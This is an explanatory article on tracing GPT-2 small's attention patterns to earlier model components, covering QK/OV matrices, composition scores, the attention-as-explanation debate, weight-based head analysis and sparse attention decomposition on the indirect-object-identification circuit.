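# Tracing attention patterns to model components in GPT-2

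## GPT-2's attention heads and what there is to trace

A transformer language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. Its attention heads are the only parts that carry information from one token's position to another. At every token, each head divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, then copies information from the tokens it attends to. Tracing an attention pattern means finding which weights and which earlier parts of the model make a head attend where it does, and usually also following how the copied information affects the prediction.

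Much of this work uses GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads (144 in total) followed by an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one token at a time. "Head 9.6" means layer 9, head 6, counting both from 0. For each token, the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers called the residual stream, which every head and MLP reads from and adds to. The vectors inside each head have only 64 numbers.

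Three details of GPT-2's design matter later. It uses learned absolute positional embeddings, which means it adds a trained vector for each position in the text to the token's embedding before layer 0. Its attention heads have biases, which are constants they add regardless of the input. Many newer models omit some of these biases. A normalisation step called LayerNorm rescales the residual stream each time a layer reads from it.

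GPT-2 small is very weak by 2026 standards, but researchers still use it because its weights are free to download, it is small, and some of its circuits are already known. A circuit is a set of components and connections said to carry out some behaviour. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, call the model a "model organism" for tracing and test their method partly by checking whether it recovers a circuit that others had found. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026), which compares GPT-2 with its compressed six-layer version DistilGPT-2, also starts from two known circuits, one for choosing the right name to end a sentence and one for comparing years. The drawback of relying on such a well-studied model is that a method's success may depend partly on the model itself.

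### One head, step by step

Suppose GPT-2 reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It should continue with "Mary", and Head 9.9 tends to attend from the final "to" back to "Mary". Here "to" is the destination token, the one that attends, and "Mary" is the source token, though some papers call the attending token the source. The residual stream at token $i$ after LayerNorm is $x_i$, a row of 768 numbers.

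1. It computes a query at the destination, $q_i = x_i W_Q + b_Q$, where $W_Q$ is a 768-by-64 matrix of trained weights and $b_Q$ is a bias.
2. It computes a key at every token, $k_j = x_j W_K + b_K$.
3. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by $\sqrt{64} = 8$. This is the attention score, $s_{ij} = q_i k_j^\top / 8$.
4. The causal mask sets the score of every token after the destination to minus infinity, so the head cannot read ahead.
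5. Softmax turns the remaining scores into attention weights, $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_m e^{s_{im}}$, which are positive and sum to one.
6. It computes a value at every token, $v_j = x_j W_V + b_V$.
7. It averages the values using the attention weights, multiplies the result by a 64-by-768 matrix $W_O$, and adds the product to the residual stream at the destination.

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. If three tokens score 3, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and adding 5 to all three scores leaves the weights unchanged. Any part of a score that is the same for every token therefore doesn't need explaining.

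### The residual stream as a sum

Most later work uses the description of the transformer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In this description, components only add to the residual stream and never overwrite it. Each of the 12 heads in an attention layer adds its own output. The usual description makes the heads look entangled because it stacks their results and multiplies the stack by one output matrix, but splitting that matrix into one block per head shows that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent.

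So when Head 9.9 reads the stream at some token, the vector there (before LayerNorm) is

$$e_i + p_i + \sum_{l=0}^{8}\Big(\sum_{h=0}^{11} o_i^{\,l.h} + m_i^{\,l}\Big) + \text{constant biases},$$

where $e_i$ is the token embedding, $p_i$ the positional embedding, $o_i^{\,l.h}$ the output of Head $l.h$ and $m_i^{\,l}$ the output of the MLP in layer $l$. That is 2 embeddings, 108 heads and 9 MLPs, or 119 pieces. The sum is exact, with no approximation anywhere.

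Multiplying by $W_Q$ is linear, so the query splits into the same 119 contributions plus a bias, and so do the keys and values. A score multiplies a query by a key, so it splits into 119 × 119 = 14,161 pairs of contributions, biases aside. Most of the difficulty is in finding the few pairs that matter. What Head 8.6 adds also depends on what every earlier layer wrote, so the contributions are not independent causes.

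LayerNorm is the one obstacle to this neat accounting. It transforms the stream as

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma(x)} + \beta,$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 768 numbers, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. As Franco and Crovella lay out, three of its four steps can move into the neighbouring weights without changing what the model computes. Subtracting the mean becomes unnecessary if every matrix that writes to the stream writes vectors with mean zero. Multiplying by $\gamma$ goes into $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and adding $\beta$ goes into the biases.

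The division by $\sigma$ remains. In any single run, $\sigma$ is one number for each token at each read, so a researcher can record it and divide every piece by it, and the sum stays exact. The sum is no longer exact if someone changes the run, because removing one piece changes $\sigma$ and so rescales all the others. How much this matters depends on the size of the change. Franco and Crovella's edits to the stream typically altered its length by less than 1%, and a fixed scale is safe for edits that small. It may not be safe for deleting a whole MLP's output. Elhage and colleagues also note that routes through different layers pick up different scale factors, which makes their sizes hard to compare.

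### The QK and OV matrices

Leave the biases out for a moment and substitute the query and key into the score:

$$s_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{8}\, x_i\, W_Q W_K^\top\, x_j^\top.$$

The two weight matrices appear only as a product, the QK matrix $W_Q W_K^\top$, so the product is the thing to study. Multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible 64-by-64 matrix and compensating in $W_K$ leaves every score unchanged, so the individual entries of a query have no meaning by themselves. The QK matrix is 768 by 768 but has rank at most 64, so the score depends on at most 64 independent directions of the destination vector and 64 of the source vector.

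The same substitution on the output side gives

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j\, W_V W_O + b_V W_O,$$

with the OV matrix $W_V W_O$, again of rank 64 at most. The value bias contributes the same constant whichever tokens the head attends to, because the attention weights sum to one. (There is also an output bias, which the layer adds once.) Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns, so their formulas read $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_O W_V$, but these are the same objects up to a transpose. The gain from writing a head this way is that its two jobs come apart. The QK matrix, with the biases, sets where the head attends, and the OV matrix sets what it writes once it attends there.

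Now put the biases back. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, write the score out as four terms:

$$8\,s_{ij} = \underbrace{x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top}_{\text{both tokens}} + \underbrace{x_i W_Q b_K^\top}_{\text{destination only}} + \underbrace{b_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top}_{\text{source only}} + \underbrace{b_Q b_K^\top}_{\text{constant}}.$$

For a fixed destination token, the second and fourth terms do not depend on the source token $j$, so they add the same amount $c_i$ to every score in the row. The factor $e^{c_i}$ then appears in the numerator of the softmax and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The key bias $b_K$ appears only in those two terms, so it cannot change the attention pattern. Setting it to zero in all 144 heads would leave GPT-2's predictions unchanged.

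Splitting up a raw attention score can mislead. An earlier component can add a great deal to the score between "to" and "Mary" without affecting the pattern, if it adds the same amount to the score between "to" and every other token. The trace should therefore explain why "Mary" scores higher than the other tokens.

The third term survives and gives some source tokens an advantage at every destination, regardless of what the destination contains. Ran-Milo and colleagues find that it contributes to GPT-2's tendency to attend to the first token.

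### Three questions and three kinds of composition

For Head 9.9 at the final "to", there are three separate things to explain.

- **Why does it attend to "Mary" and not to "John"?** The answer involves the QK matrix, the query bias, and whatever earlier components wrote at each of these tokens.
- **What does it move?** This depends on the OV matrix and on the contents of the residual stream at "Mary", which by layer 9 may include a good deal besides the name.
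- **What does that do to the output?** The head's contribution can pass straight to the unembedding, the final matrix that turns the residual stream into a raw score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. Later heads and MLPs can also read it, amplify it or cancel it.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, a head can attend strongly to a token and move almost no information from it.

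Answering the first two questions requires tracing back to earlier heads. Elhage and colleagues name each link after the input to the later head that the earlier head changes. In Q-composition, the earlier head writes at the destination and changes the later head's query. For example, Head 8.6 writes at the final "to", and its output affects which name Head 9.9 attends to. In K-composition, the earlier head writes at the source and changes the later head's key. Suppose "Mary Smith" occurs early in a text and the model has just read "Mary" again. A previous-token head has already written at "Smith" that the token before it was "Mary". A later head whose query matches this information will attend to "Smith", which is likely to come next.

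V-composition changes the information the later head moves but not its attention pattern. For example, if two previous-token heads are in successive layers, the first can copy information from token 5 to token 6, and the second can then copy it from token 6 to token 7. The information moves two tokens, although neither head attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it has its own attention pattern (the product of the two patterns) and its own OV matrix (the product of the two OV matrices).

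"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" found that K-composition was important in the two-layer model it studied, while V-composition contributed little. It suggested that virtual heads might matter more in larger models. Its toy models had no MLPs, but GPT-2 has them, and an MLP can change a later head's queries, keys or values just as an earlier head can. Researchers estimate the strength of these links from the weights alone with composition scores, and they can isolate V-composition by freezing attention patterns during a run.

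### What an attention map leaves out

An attention map is a picture of one head's attention weights on one text. It is easy to make and tempting to read as an explanation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how transformers set off a wave of attention visualisation, followed by a dispute over whether attention explained anything. The best-known exchange, in 2019, was about older models, LSTMs with a single attention layer on top. LSTMs are recurrent networks, which read a text word by word.

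Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show which words are responsible for a prediction. If they do, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, such as how much the output changes when a word changes slightly. They agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of about 0.37 on film reviews, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Changing the weights should also change the prediction, but often it did not. In one negative review, the model attended mostly to "waste". When Jain and Wallace constructed weights that attended to "was" instead, the output was still 0.01, which is firmly negative. Shuffling the weights in that review typically changed the output by 0.006.

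They suspected that the recurrent network was lowering the correlation, because by the time attention acts on "waste", the vector at that position may already hold information from the whole review. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that handled each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. GPT-2 can have the same problem after its first attention layer, since the residual stream at a token no longer describes only that token.

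Within months, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the correlation results but objected to how the substituted weights were chosen. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, independently of the parameters that compute attention, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce them. A classifier that reduces a 179-word review to one number will also give the same number under many different weightings. On some of the datasets, attention was hardly needed. Forcing it to be uniform on one set of news articles lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960.

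Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to match the original predictions while attending differently. This worked, though the patterns differed less from the originals than the hand-built ones had. To test these adversarial patterns, they used them to weight the words in a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, that network scored 0.905 with the original attention weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. On one medical dataset, though, the adversarial weights did as well as the originals. They concluded that the original attention had captured something real about which words matter. But they granted that alternative patterns exist, and that this should worry anyone who wants the one faithful account of a prediction rather than a plausible one.

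Both sides seem right about what they measured, but neither measured what circuit tracing is meant to explain. Changing the attention weights and watching the output tests the third question, what attention does to the prediction. The debate hardly addressed why the model attends to "waste" in the first place. Wiegreffe and Pinter came closest when they objected that trained parameters compute the weights and that nobody should treat the weights as free-standing. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) instead argued that researchers who want to rank input words by importance should use saliency methods, which exist for that purpose, and stop arguing about attention.

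In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a head's output depends on both the attention weight and the vector it multiplies. They measured the length of the whole product, $\lVert A_{ij}(x_j W_V + b_V) W_O \rVert$, in BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions. BERT's heads attend heavily to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but the vectors they take from it are short. Across the model, the attention weight on separators and the length of the vector it multiplies had a rank correlation of −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary tokens, so heavy attention and small vectors largely cancelled out. This fits an earlier finding that changing the attention on separators barely affected BERT's predictions.

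Elhage and colleagues used a similar weighting for their own models, where heads attend to a default token when nothing in the text matches. The weighting improves on the unweighted attention map, but it is limited because a vector's length measures how much a head moves without identifying what it moves. A long vector can also point in a direction that no later component reads.

None of this addresses the first question, for which Elhage and colleagues provide the clearest example. The attention map shows a head attending to "Smith", the token that followed "Mary" last time, and the head raises that token's probability. But the map does not show that an earlier head made the match possible by writing to the "Smith" position. Saliency methods may not show it either. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, the softmax is saturated, and small changes to the key barely change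 the attention weight. A gradient-based method would then give little credit to the first "Mary", on which the match depends.

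## What the weights alone show

A head's QK and OV matrices are the same for every text, so researchers can study them without running the model. But their rows and columns correspond to coordinates of the residual stream, which have no obvious meaning. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiplied each matrix out to the vocabulary, so that its rows and columns correspond to tokens instead.

### Multiplying a head out to the vocabulary

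Let $W_E$ be the embedding matrix, which holds a row of 768 numbers for each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, and let $W_U$ be the unembedding matrix. Leaving aside position, biases and LayerNorm, the two expanded matrices are

$$W_E\,W_Q W_K^\top\,W_E^\top \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_E\,W_V W_O\,W_U .$$

In the first matrix, the entry in row "to" and column "Mary" is proportional to what the attention score from "to" to "Mary" would be if the residual stream at each position held only that token's embedding. In the second, the row for "Mary" lists how much the head would raise or lower each token's logit if it put all its attention on "Mary". Each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, so researchers usually search for the largest ones or compute a summary.

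For a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, these two tables describe almost everything a head does and even predict some of its mistakes. The first table links the source token to the destination, and the second links the source token to the output, but neither links all three. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind in their models. They also warn that entries in different rows of the first table are not comparable, because softmax is applied separately for each destination token.

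The tables leave out much more in GPT-2, because they show only how Head 9.9 would treat the token embedding, which is just one of the 119 pieces the head reads. According to Elhelo and Geva (2024, *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*), two common adjustments bring the tables closer to the real model: passing the embeddings through the first MLP before they reach the head, and applying the final LayerNorm before the unembedding.

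### Testing for copying

Many heads copy, meaning that when they attend to a token, they raise that token's logit. Elhage and colleagues wanted a single number that would detect this and chose to use the eigenvalues of the expanded OV matrix, $M = W_E W_V W_O W_U$. An eigenvector of $M$ is a weighted mix of tokens $v$ for which $vM = \lambda v$. If the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is positive, attending to that mix raises the logits of the same mix, which is a kind of copying. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many that are complex, so a head whose eigenvalues are nearly all positive is easy to distinguish from a random one.

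The calculation takes little compute even though $M$ is large. Moving a factor from the front of a matrix product to the back leaves the nonzero eigenvalues unchanged, so $M$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $W_O W_U W_E W_V$, which is only 64 by 64. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, the test classified 10 as copying heads, which agreed with inspection by hand.

However, positive eigenvalues do not guarantee that every token raises its own logit. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and a head with

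$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 1 and 3, both positive, yet attending to A lowers A's logit by 1. This can happen because the eigenvectors are not perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases and describe heads that pass the test as copying "on average". This is literally true because the eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, which lists each token's effect on itself. In slightly larger models, they also saw heads that copy gender, number or tense rather than the exact word, and they had no settled definition of copying that covered both kinds.

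Elhelo and Geva built a more specific test, called MAPS. They collect pairs of tokens that express a relation, such as (France, Paris) for country and capital. For each pair, they check whether the "Paris" entry is among the ten highest in the "France" row of $M$. For copying in GPT-2, the entry has to be the highest. If at least 15% of the pairs pass, they count the head as implementing the relation. To find heads that suppress a token, they run the same check on $-M$.

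The study scored heads from their weights for 20 relations in six models, including GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, and compared the scores with what the heads do on real prompts such as "This is a document about England". In Llama-3.1 8B, the scores correlated at 0.71 to 0.95 with the heads' actual outputs for most relations when the last token could attend only to itself. With normal attention, the agreement mostly remained, but it fell sharply for some relations, such as from 0.67 to 0.36 for naming a word's last letter. GPT-2 XL also had some larger drops. Removing heads gave stronger evidence. In Pythia 12B, removing the country-to-capital heads cut accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95%.

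In GPT-2 small, MAPS found all the heads that earlier work had identified as copying or suppressing names, plus 25 others that do something similar. Elhelo and Geva suggest that the extra heads may serve other tasks. The weights alone can't show whether they do, because a head that would copy a name if it attended to one may rarely attend to names. MAPS ignores the QK matrix, as well as the value and output biases. GPT-4o described a pattern in MAPS's strongest token mappings for 60–96% of heads in the middle and upper layers of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, but for only 20–60% in the early and last layers.

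### Scoring the link between two heads

The weights can also show how strongly one head could affect another's queries, keys or values. Suppose an earlier head with OV matrix $W_{OV}$ adds $u\,W_{OV}$ to the residual stream at some token, where $u$ is the attention-weighted average of the head's input vectors. Let $W_{QK}$ be the QK matrix of a later head. If that token is the destination, the earlier head's output adds $u\,W_{OV} W_{QK}\,x_j^\top$ to the later head's attention score (before the division by 8). If the token is the source, the output adds $x_i\,W_{QK} W_{OV}^\top\,u^\top$. The products $W_{OV} W_{QK}$ and $W_{QK} W_{OV}^\top$ depend only on the weights.

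Elhage and colleagues turned the size of each product into a composition score:

$$C_Q = \frac{\lVert W_{OV} W_{QK}\rVert}{\lVert W_{OV}\rVert\,\lVert W_{QK}\rVert},\qquad
C_K = \frac{\lVert W_{QK} W_{OV}^\top\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert},\qquad
C_V = \frac{\lVert W_{OV} W_{OV}'\rVert}{\lVert W_{OV}\rVert\,\lVert W_{OV}'\rVert}.$$

Here $W_{OV}'$ is the reader's OV matrix, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A writer can also affect both the destination and source sides of the same attention score. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) proves that the corresponding score for this combined term cannot exceed $C_Q$ or $C_K$. In GPT-2 small, it is at most 0.35 times the smaller of the two.

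Singular value decomposition (SVD) makes it clearer what the score measures. SVD writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece of an OV matrix reads one direction of the residual stream and writes another, with a strength called its singular value. Each piece of a QK matrix pairs one direction at the destination with one at the source. A GPT-2 head has at most 64 pieces in each matrix. Let $q_\ell$ be the share of the writer's total squared strength in its piece $\ell$, let $p_k$ be the same share for the reader's piece $k$, and let $\theta_{k\ell}$ be the angle between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. Wang shows that

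$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\,q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}.$$

So the score is high when the writer's strongest output directions line up with the reader's strongest input directions.

Two unrelated heads also get a score above zero, because random directions are never exactly perpendicular. The squared cosines between a random direction and the $d = 768$ axes of GPT-2 small's residual stream add up to 1, so on average each is $1/d$. Since $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines, its chance level is exactly $1/d$ whatever the singular values are, which corresponds to a composition score of about 0.036. Elhage and colleagues had instead estimated the chance level using random matrices of the same shape and subtracted that estimate.

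The chance level alone does not show whether a score of, say, 0.045 is unusual. That depends on how much scores vary by chance, for which Wang also gives an exact formula. In terms of the shares above, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}[C^2] = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 - \tfrac{1}{d}\Big)\Big(\sum_\ell q_\ell^2 - \tfrac{1}{d}\Big).$$

Heads that concentrate their strength in a few directions have more variable scores, so a raw score that is unusual for one pair can be ordinary for another.

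The score is also easy to compute incorrectly. Elhage and colleagues later corrected their diagram of composition in a two-layer model because their code had moved a factor from one end of a matrix product to the other. This does not matter for eigenvalues, but it changes the Frobenius norm. The corrected diagram showed more links between heads than the original.

### Channels of one or two dimensions

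*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tried the composition score in GPT-2 small on pairs of heads that earlier experiments had connected. At first, these pairs did not reliably score higher than random heads. The main case was the four "inhibition heads" (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), which turn Head 9.9's attention away from a repeated name.

Using SVD to split each writer's OV matrix into its 64 components, and scoring each component separately against the reader, gave much cleaner results. The score linking component 2 of Head 8.6 (counting from 0) to Head 9.9's queries was five standard deviations above the average for Head 8.6's components. The largest of 64 normally distributed scores would typically be a little over two standard deviations above the average, so picking the highest of many scores is unlikely to explain the result. Each of the other inhibition heads also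 had one dominant component. Two components of Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, connected strongly to Head 7.9's values.

The formula for $C^2$ explains how a full-matrix score can hide such a channel. The squared score of a whole OV matrix is the average of its components' squared scores, weighted by each component's share $q_\ell$. Suppose all 64 components are equally strong and one scores five times as high as the rest. The full matrix then scores only about 17% higher than it would if that component matched the others, which is easy to miss given the normal differences between heads.

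To test whether these components matter when the model runs, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value of a head's OV matrix to zero, rebuilt $W_V$ and $W_O$ from what was left, and ran the edited model on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They measured the inhibition score, which is Head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the best-scoring component from one head generally cut the score by 7–14%, except in Head 7.3, where it had little effect.

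Each cut of 7–14% came from removing only one of 64 components from one head and leaving the other three inhibition heads unchanged. A second experiment did the reverse and kept only one component in each inhibition head. The inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when the best-scoring components were kept, and to 0.04 when the components with the largest singular values were kept. The direction in which a head writes most strongly can therefore be nearly irrelevant to a particular later head.

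The method did not always work. No component stood out in the link from Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, to the keys of Head 5.5. Merullo and colleagues used composition scores alone to recover much of the circuit for choosing names, but they started from component 6 of Head 7.9, which they already knew was part of the circuit. Without that starting point, a researcher would have to sort through far more candidates.

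### A map of every pair of heads

Wang returned to full matrices and scored every possible link in the model. Wang's "coupling coefficient" extends the composition score to include single MLP neurons and the embedding matrices as writers or readers. Before scoring, Wang folded LayerNorm's fixed parts into the weights, as described earlier for the residual stream. The remaining scale factor multiplies everything a head reads at a given token equally, so it does not change how writers rank for a given reader.

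GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which the writer is in an earlier layer than the reader. With separate scores for queries, keys and values, that makes 28,512 possible links. Most of them are far from the chance level:

| Link | At least two standard deviations above chance | At least two below chance |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 61% | 27% |
| Keys | 55% | 34% |
| Values | 25% | 65% |

Each of these figures is about 2% in a randomly initialised model of the same shape, so training pushes many pairs of heads together and many others apart. For values, it mostly pushes them apart. The reason is unknown.

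Almost half of all links are above chance, so Wang needed a stricter standard for choosing the important ones. Wang compared each link with others of the same type that span the same number of layers, and selected it only if it was far above the group's median. Allowing for 5% false discoveries, this selected 1,051 of the 28,512 links, or 3.7%.

The selected pairs of heads are typically five layers apart, compared with four for all eligible pairs. About 6% of pairs in neighbouring layers have a selected link, compared with 11–14% of pairs seven or more layers apart. The selection compares each link only with others of the same length, so these percentages show how often a link is exceptional for its distance, not whether heads generally couple more strongly over long distances. When link strength is measured against chance instead, the densest group of strong links runs from heads in layers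 2–6 to heads one to three layers later.

### Why full-matrix scores failed in one study and worked in another

Merullo and colleagues found full-matrix scores too noisy to use, while Wang built a whole map from them. They reached different results partly because they compared the scores with different baselines. Merullo and colleagues tested whether known pairs scored higher than random heads. Because 61% of query links are well above chance, a random head will often score high too.

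The differences are also small in absolute terms, even when statistically clear. In Wang's example, Head 4.7 writing to Head 8.10 scores 15.7 standard deviations above chance, while two completely perpendicular heads would score 36 below it. So $C^2$ for this pair is about 1.44 times its chance level, and $C$ is only about 1.2 times. Comparison with an exact baseline can reveal this 20% increase, which is invisible in a chart of raw scores.

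The kind of channel probably matters as well. Wang reports recovering the induction circuit from the strongest links, and Head 4.11 ranks in the map as the top writer into the keys of every induction head, including 5.5. Merullo and colleagues found no outstanding component for that same link. If the link is spread over many directions, a full-matrix score should detect it even though a search for one dominant component should miss it. The inhibition heads are the opposite case, with one strong direction among 64. This explanation would reconcile the two results, but it rests on very few links, and nobody seems to have tested it across the whole model.

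Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, blame the singular values. The composition score gives most weight to the directions in which a head reads or writes strongly, and it changes substantially when researchers preprocess the weights, for example by folding in LayerNorm. Their alternative ignores strength. It takes the 64-dimensional space that the writer's $W_O$ can write to and the 64-dimensional space that the reader's $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$ can read, and measures how much they overlap:

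$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i .$$

The first angle $\theta_1$ is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. Identical spaces score 64, and two random spaces average $64 \times 64 / 768$, or about 5.3.

Over all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the projection kernel and the composition score largely agree, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Some of that drop comes from the selection itself, which includes many pairs that score high on only one measure. Still, a researcher who looks only at the top of each ranking will get quite different heads from the two measures.

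The 20 strongest query links under the projection kernel include a link from inhibition Head 8.10 to Head 9.6, which copies names. The 20 strongest key links include several from previous-token heads to induction heads. The composition score's top links more often join heads with no known role. This favours the projection kernel, but the known roles come mostly from one well-studied task, and a head with no known role may still do something important. The value links were hard to interpret under the projection kernel too.

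Ignoring strength can also overstate a direction's importance. As Wang points out, a head's key weights can read a direction that its query weights hardly ever match, and such a direction has almost no effect on attention. The composition score gives it almost no weight, while a measure that uses $W_K$ alone counts it in full.

### Possible channels and used ones

All these scores show which heads could affect each other. Wang describes the map as showing "potential connectivity, not traffic". Whether the model uses a channel on a given text depends on what the earlier head writes there and at which token, and on what else is in the residual stream.

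A component with a strong link in the weights can have little effect on the model's behavior. When Merullo and colleagues searched every earlier head for components linked to Head 9.9's queries, component 0 of Head 8.3 scored highest, but removing it changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. On other text, Head 8.3 seems to attend to plausible continuations. After "I saw the book. I am reading the", it puts about 35% of its attention on "book", compared with about 5% when the verb does not fit the noun. Adding a large multiple of the component's output direction to the residual stream raised Head 9.9's attention to the tokens that Head 8.3 attended to, but only from 9% to 12% on average and not in every example.

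The composition scores also leave out softmax and the query bias. A component with a high query composition score has no effect on the attention pattern if it raises every source token's attention score equally. The composition score can also miss a real influence on attention if an earlier head writes the direction that the query bias favours but the QK matrix reads that direction weakly.

MLPs are the largest omission in head-to-head scores. At least one MLP stands between any two heads in different layers. The composition score measures only what passes directly from one head to the other through the residual stream, but the earlier head's output can also enter an MLP, which writes something different for the later head to read. Wang's map includes both halves of such a route because it treats each of GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons as a component that reads one direction and writes another.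 Many of these neurons appear to be connected, since 140,927 neuron-to-neuron pairs have a cosine of at least 0.2 in absolute value, where chance predicts about 14. But the two halves of a route through a neuron cannot be multiplied together like two matrices, because the neuron applies a nonlinear function between them. How much of the head's signal gets through therefore depends on everything else the neuron reads at that token.

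## Splitting one attention score into contributions from earlier components

Once the model has run on a text, every earlier component's output at every token is a known vector, so a researcher can calculate exactly how much each output added to an attention score.

### Pairs of components, then directions

Let $o_i^a$ be what component $a$ wrote at token $i$, already divided by the LayerNorm scale recorded in that run. Leaving biases aside, the score from destination $i$ to source $j$ is

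$$s_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{8}\sum_a\sum_b o_i^a\, W_Q W_K^\top\, (o_j^b)^\top .$$

For Head 9.9, the attention score is the sum of the 14,161 terms described earlier. Each term pairs a component that wrote at the destination with one that wrote at the source, such as Head 8.6 at the final "to" and the layer-0 MLP at "Mary".

Researchers usually sum these terms over the components at one token, which gives a single contribution for each component at the other. Suppose a head compares a destination token and a source token along a single direction, and two components have written to each. The destination components contribute 3 and 1 along that direction, and the source components contribute 2 and 1. The score is (3 + 1) × (2 + 1) = 12, the sum of the pairwise terms 6, 3, 2 and 1. Splitting it by destination component gives 9 and 3, and splitting it by source component gives 8 and 4. Each split accounts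 for the whole score, so adding the contributions from both would count it twice.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) of the QK matrix splits each pair further. If piece $k$ has strength $\sigma_k$ and pairs direction $u_k$ at the destination with direction $v_k$ at the source, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{8}\sum_a\sum_b\sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(o_i^a\cdot u_k)\,(v_k\cdot o_j^b),$$

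which has 906,304 terms for Head 9.9. The sum is still exact, but so is the sum in any other set of perpendicular directions that covers the space the head reads. The SVD helps only if a few of its terms make up most of the score.

GPT-2's query bias also affects attention, so this sum must include it. Franco and Crovella first handled it by appending a 1 to every token's vector and adding a row and a column of bias terms to the QK matrix, which changes the matrix's singular directions. In later work, they and their colleagues kept the QK matrix unchanged and added a vector to the destination token that has the same effect as the bias. Such a vector exists because the 64 columns of $W_Q$ are linearly independent, so some vector of 768 numbers gives exactly $b_Q$ when multiplied by $W_Q$.

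### Contributions count only against rival tokens

In the earlier softmax example, three source tokens had scores of 3, 1 and 0 and weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If one component added 2 to the first score and nothing to the others, removing it leaves scores of 1, 1 and 0. The weights become about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, so the head now attends equally to the first two tokens.

Now suppose the component added 2 to all three scores. Removing it leaves 1, −1 and −2, and the attention weights do not change. This component and the previous one each supply 2 of the first token's 3 points, so they cannot be told apart from that score alone.

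A component can also change the first token's attention weight without affecting that token's score. If the component had lowered the second token's score by 2, removing it would make the scores 3, 3 and 0 and reduce the first token's weight to 0.49.

Franco, Crovella and colleagues published three tracing methods between 2024 and 2026. The methods differ most in how they deal with rival tokens.

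### Sparse attention decomposition

The first method, sparse attention decomposition, explains the score between two tokens without considering the other tokens. It combines all the components and computes one term for each of the 64 singular directions. It then treats as noise the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. If the terms were 9, 6, 2, 1, 1, −1 and −3, the last five would sum to zero and count as noise, and the first two would make up the whole score of 15.

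Franco and Crovella applied this rule to 256 prompts like the one about Mary and John. These prompts test indirect object identification (IOI), where the right answer is the sentence's indirect object. They studied only cases where a head put more than half of its attention on one token other than the first. Usually 20 or fewer of the 64 directions remained, and often only two or three. The counts were also low on 256 passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text, so the result does not depend on the IOI prompts.

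Heads tended to use the same directions from prompt to prompt, and the number of directions suited what each head does:

- Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mostly used one direction.
- Head 8.6, one of the inhibition heads, consistently used about six.
- Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, used a broad set. It has to compare everything about two tokens to tell whether they are the same.

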